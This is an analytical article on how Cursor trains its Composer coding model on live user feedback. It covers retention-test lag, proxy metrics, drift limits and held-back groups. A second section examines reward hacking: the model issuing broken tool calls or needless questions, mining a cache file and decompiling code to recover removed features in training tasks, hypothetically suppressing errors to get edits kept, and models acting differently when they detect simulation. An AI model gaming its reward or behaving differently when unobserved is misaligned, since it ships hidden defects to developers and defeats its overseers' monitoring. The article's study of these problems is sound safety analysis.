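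### Thirty-three releases in one retention test

Cursor completes 33 five-hour rounds during a seven-day retention test, so by the time the result is available, the tested model is 33 versions out of date.

Testing every release for a week would mean running more than 30 versions at once, each with its own users for the full week. If half of users normally return and the company wants to detect a fall of one percentage point, each version needs about 40,000 users, or roughly 1.3 million in total. Most of those users would be on old versions, but the training works best with data from the latest one. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor could instead update the model once a week, but would then learn much more slowly.

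Faster measures are a natural substitute. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes still in the code after fixed intervals, and uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of dissatisfaction. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company looks for several such measures to move together instead of relying on one. Agreement among measures offers less protection if training rewards those same measures, because a single shortcut may improve them all. The fast measures would also need occasional checks against slower tests, as proxies for retention do.

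The launch gate is fast enough but may be too insensitive. Composer 2 solved 61.3% of CursorBench tasks. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting a one-point fall from that level takes about 38,000 attempts per version, and a five-point fall takes about 1,500. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but a model that lost 0.1 points per release could still pass every comparison with its predecessor and be 3.3 points worse after a week. Cursor could detect this loss more easily by also comparing each new version with a fixed one from a week or a month earlier. Even so, Jain reports that tests on live traffic catch regressions that the stored tasks miss, such as code that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer.

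A group of users held back on an old version would provide that live comparison for all 33 releases together. According to ZenML, Cursor's team has discussed whether users switch to other models or leave the product, and a held-back group would suit both measures. Cursor would have to assign each team as a whole to one version or the other, because otherwise a developer on the old version may work on code that the new version wrote for a colleague. If a single release caused a bad result, Cursor could find it by testing the version from the middle of the week and then halving the remaining range each time, but with one-week tests this would take another five or six weeks. Returning to the old version would be quicker but would give up a week of improvements.

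Cursor could also limit how far the model drifts between slow tests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Kuaishou used to keep its recommender close to other policies, measures this drift without waiting for users. Cursor penalized this divergence in Composer 2's simulated training. According to the Composer 2 report, one popular way to estimate it becomes extremely noisy when two models differ a lot, which is when a drift limit matters most, so the team chose another.

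The limit must apply to the distance from a fixed version, because small steps can add up quickly. In a simple model where every update pushes in the same direction, the divergence grows with the square of the number of updates. If each update has a divergence of 0.001 from the previous version, 33 updates produce a divergence of about 1.1 from the starting point (33² × 0.001). Updates in unrelated directions would produce a total of about 0.03.

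A company could therefore release updates freely until the model diverged by a set amount from the last version that passed a retention test, then pause until a newer version passed. But divergence is an imperfect sign of harm, because a model that behaves very differently on 1% of requests may have a small average divergence, and a large divergence may reflect a real improvement. The limit would mainly control how much could go wrong before the slow retention results came in, and the company would still need the held-back group to find out whether anything had gone wrong.

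The mismatch may shrink as agents take on longer tasks. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was trying to shorten the interval between releases but would eventually have to lengthen it. With one release a day, a seven-day test would span seven versions.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real developers want working software and object when they don't get it, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

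That condition is hard to meet, and both of Composer's hacks exploited gaps in it. A developer who received a broken tool call or a needless question probably had not got what they wanted, but the reward did not reflect this. The team found the second problem by monitoring the editing rate, which it could also have done in a simulation.

Cheating in simulated tasks can also be caught without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a project. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught both cases with automated monitoring agents.

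Real users have an advantage where a simulation would have to imitate human behaviour. A simulated developer may tolerate endless questions because its designers didn't make it impatient. Cassano also says that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production.

But users notice a missing edit much sooner than a hidden flaw. Suppose a developer asks Composer to stop a program from crashing. If Composer only asks a question, the developer sees at once that nothing has changed. If it suppresses the error message and lets the program continue with corrupted data, the crash disappears, the developer keeps the edit, and Composer is rewarded. The damage may appear weeks later, when 100 or more newer versions have learned from similar edits.

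Developers are also checking less of the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* cites Cursor data showing that the share of developers who no longer personally check their agents' code rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. An edit that nobody reads can stay in place regardless of its quality. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of projects that adopted Cursor, similarly warns that acceptance rates do not show whether quality declines over months. It cites earlier work in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes written by Claude Code, another coding agent.

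Simulations work better for flaws of this kind, because a company can plant a problem, hide a test for it and check every attempt. Cursor could also learn from delayed evidence, since it already has a tool that traces finished code back to the agent request that produced it. If a later bug fix replaced that code, Cursor could count the original edit as a failure, even if the developer had been happy with it. The result would come too late for a five-hour round, but it could serve as a guardrail in the slower comparison with a held-back group.
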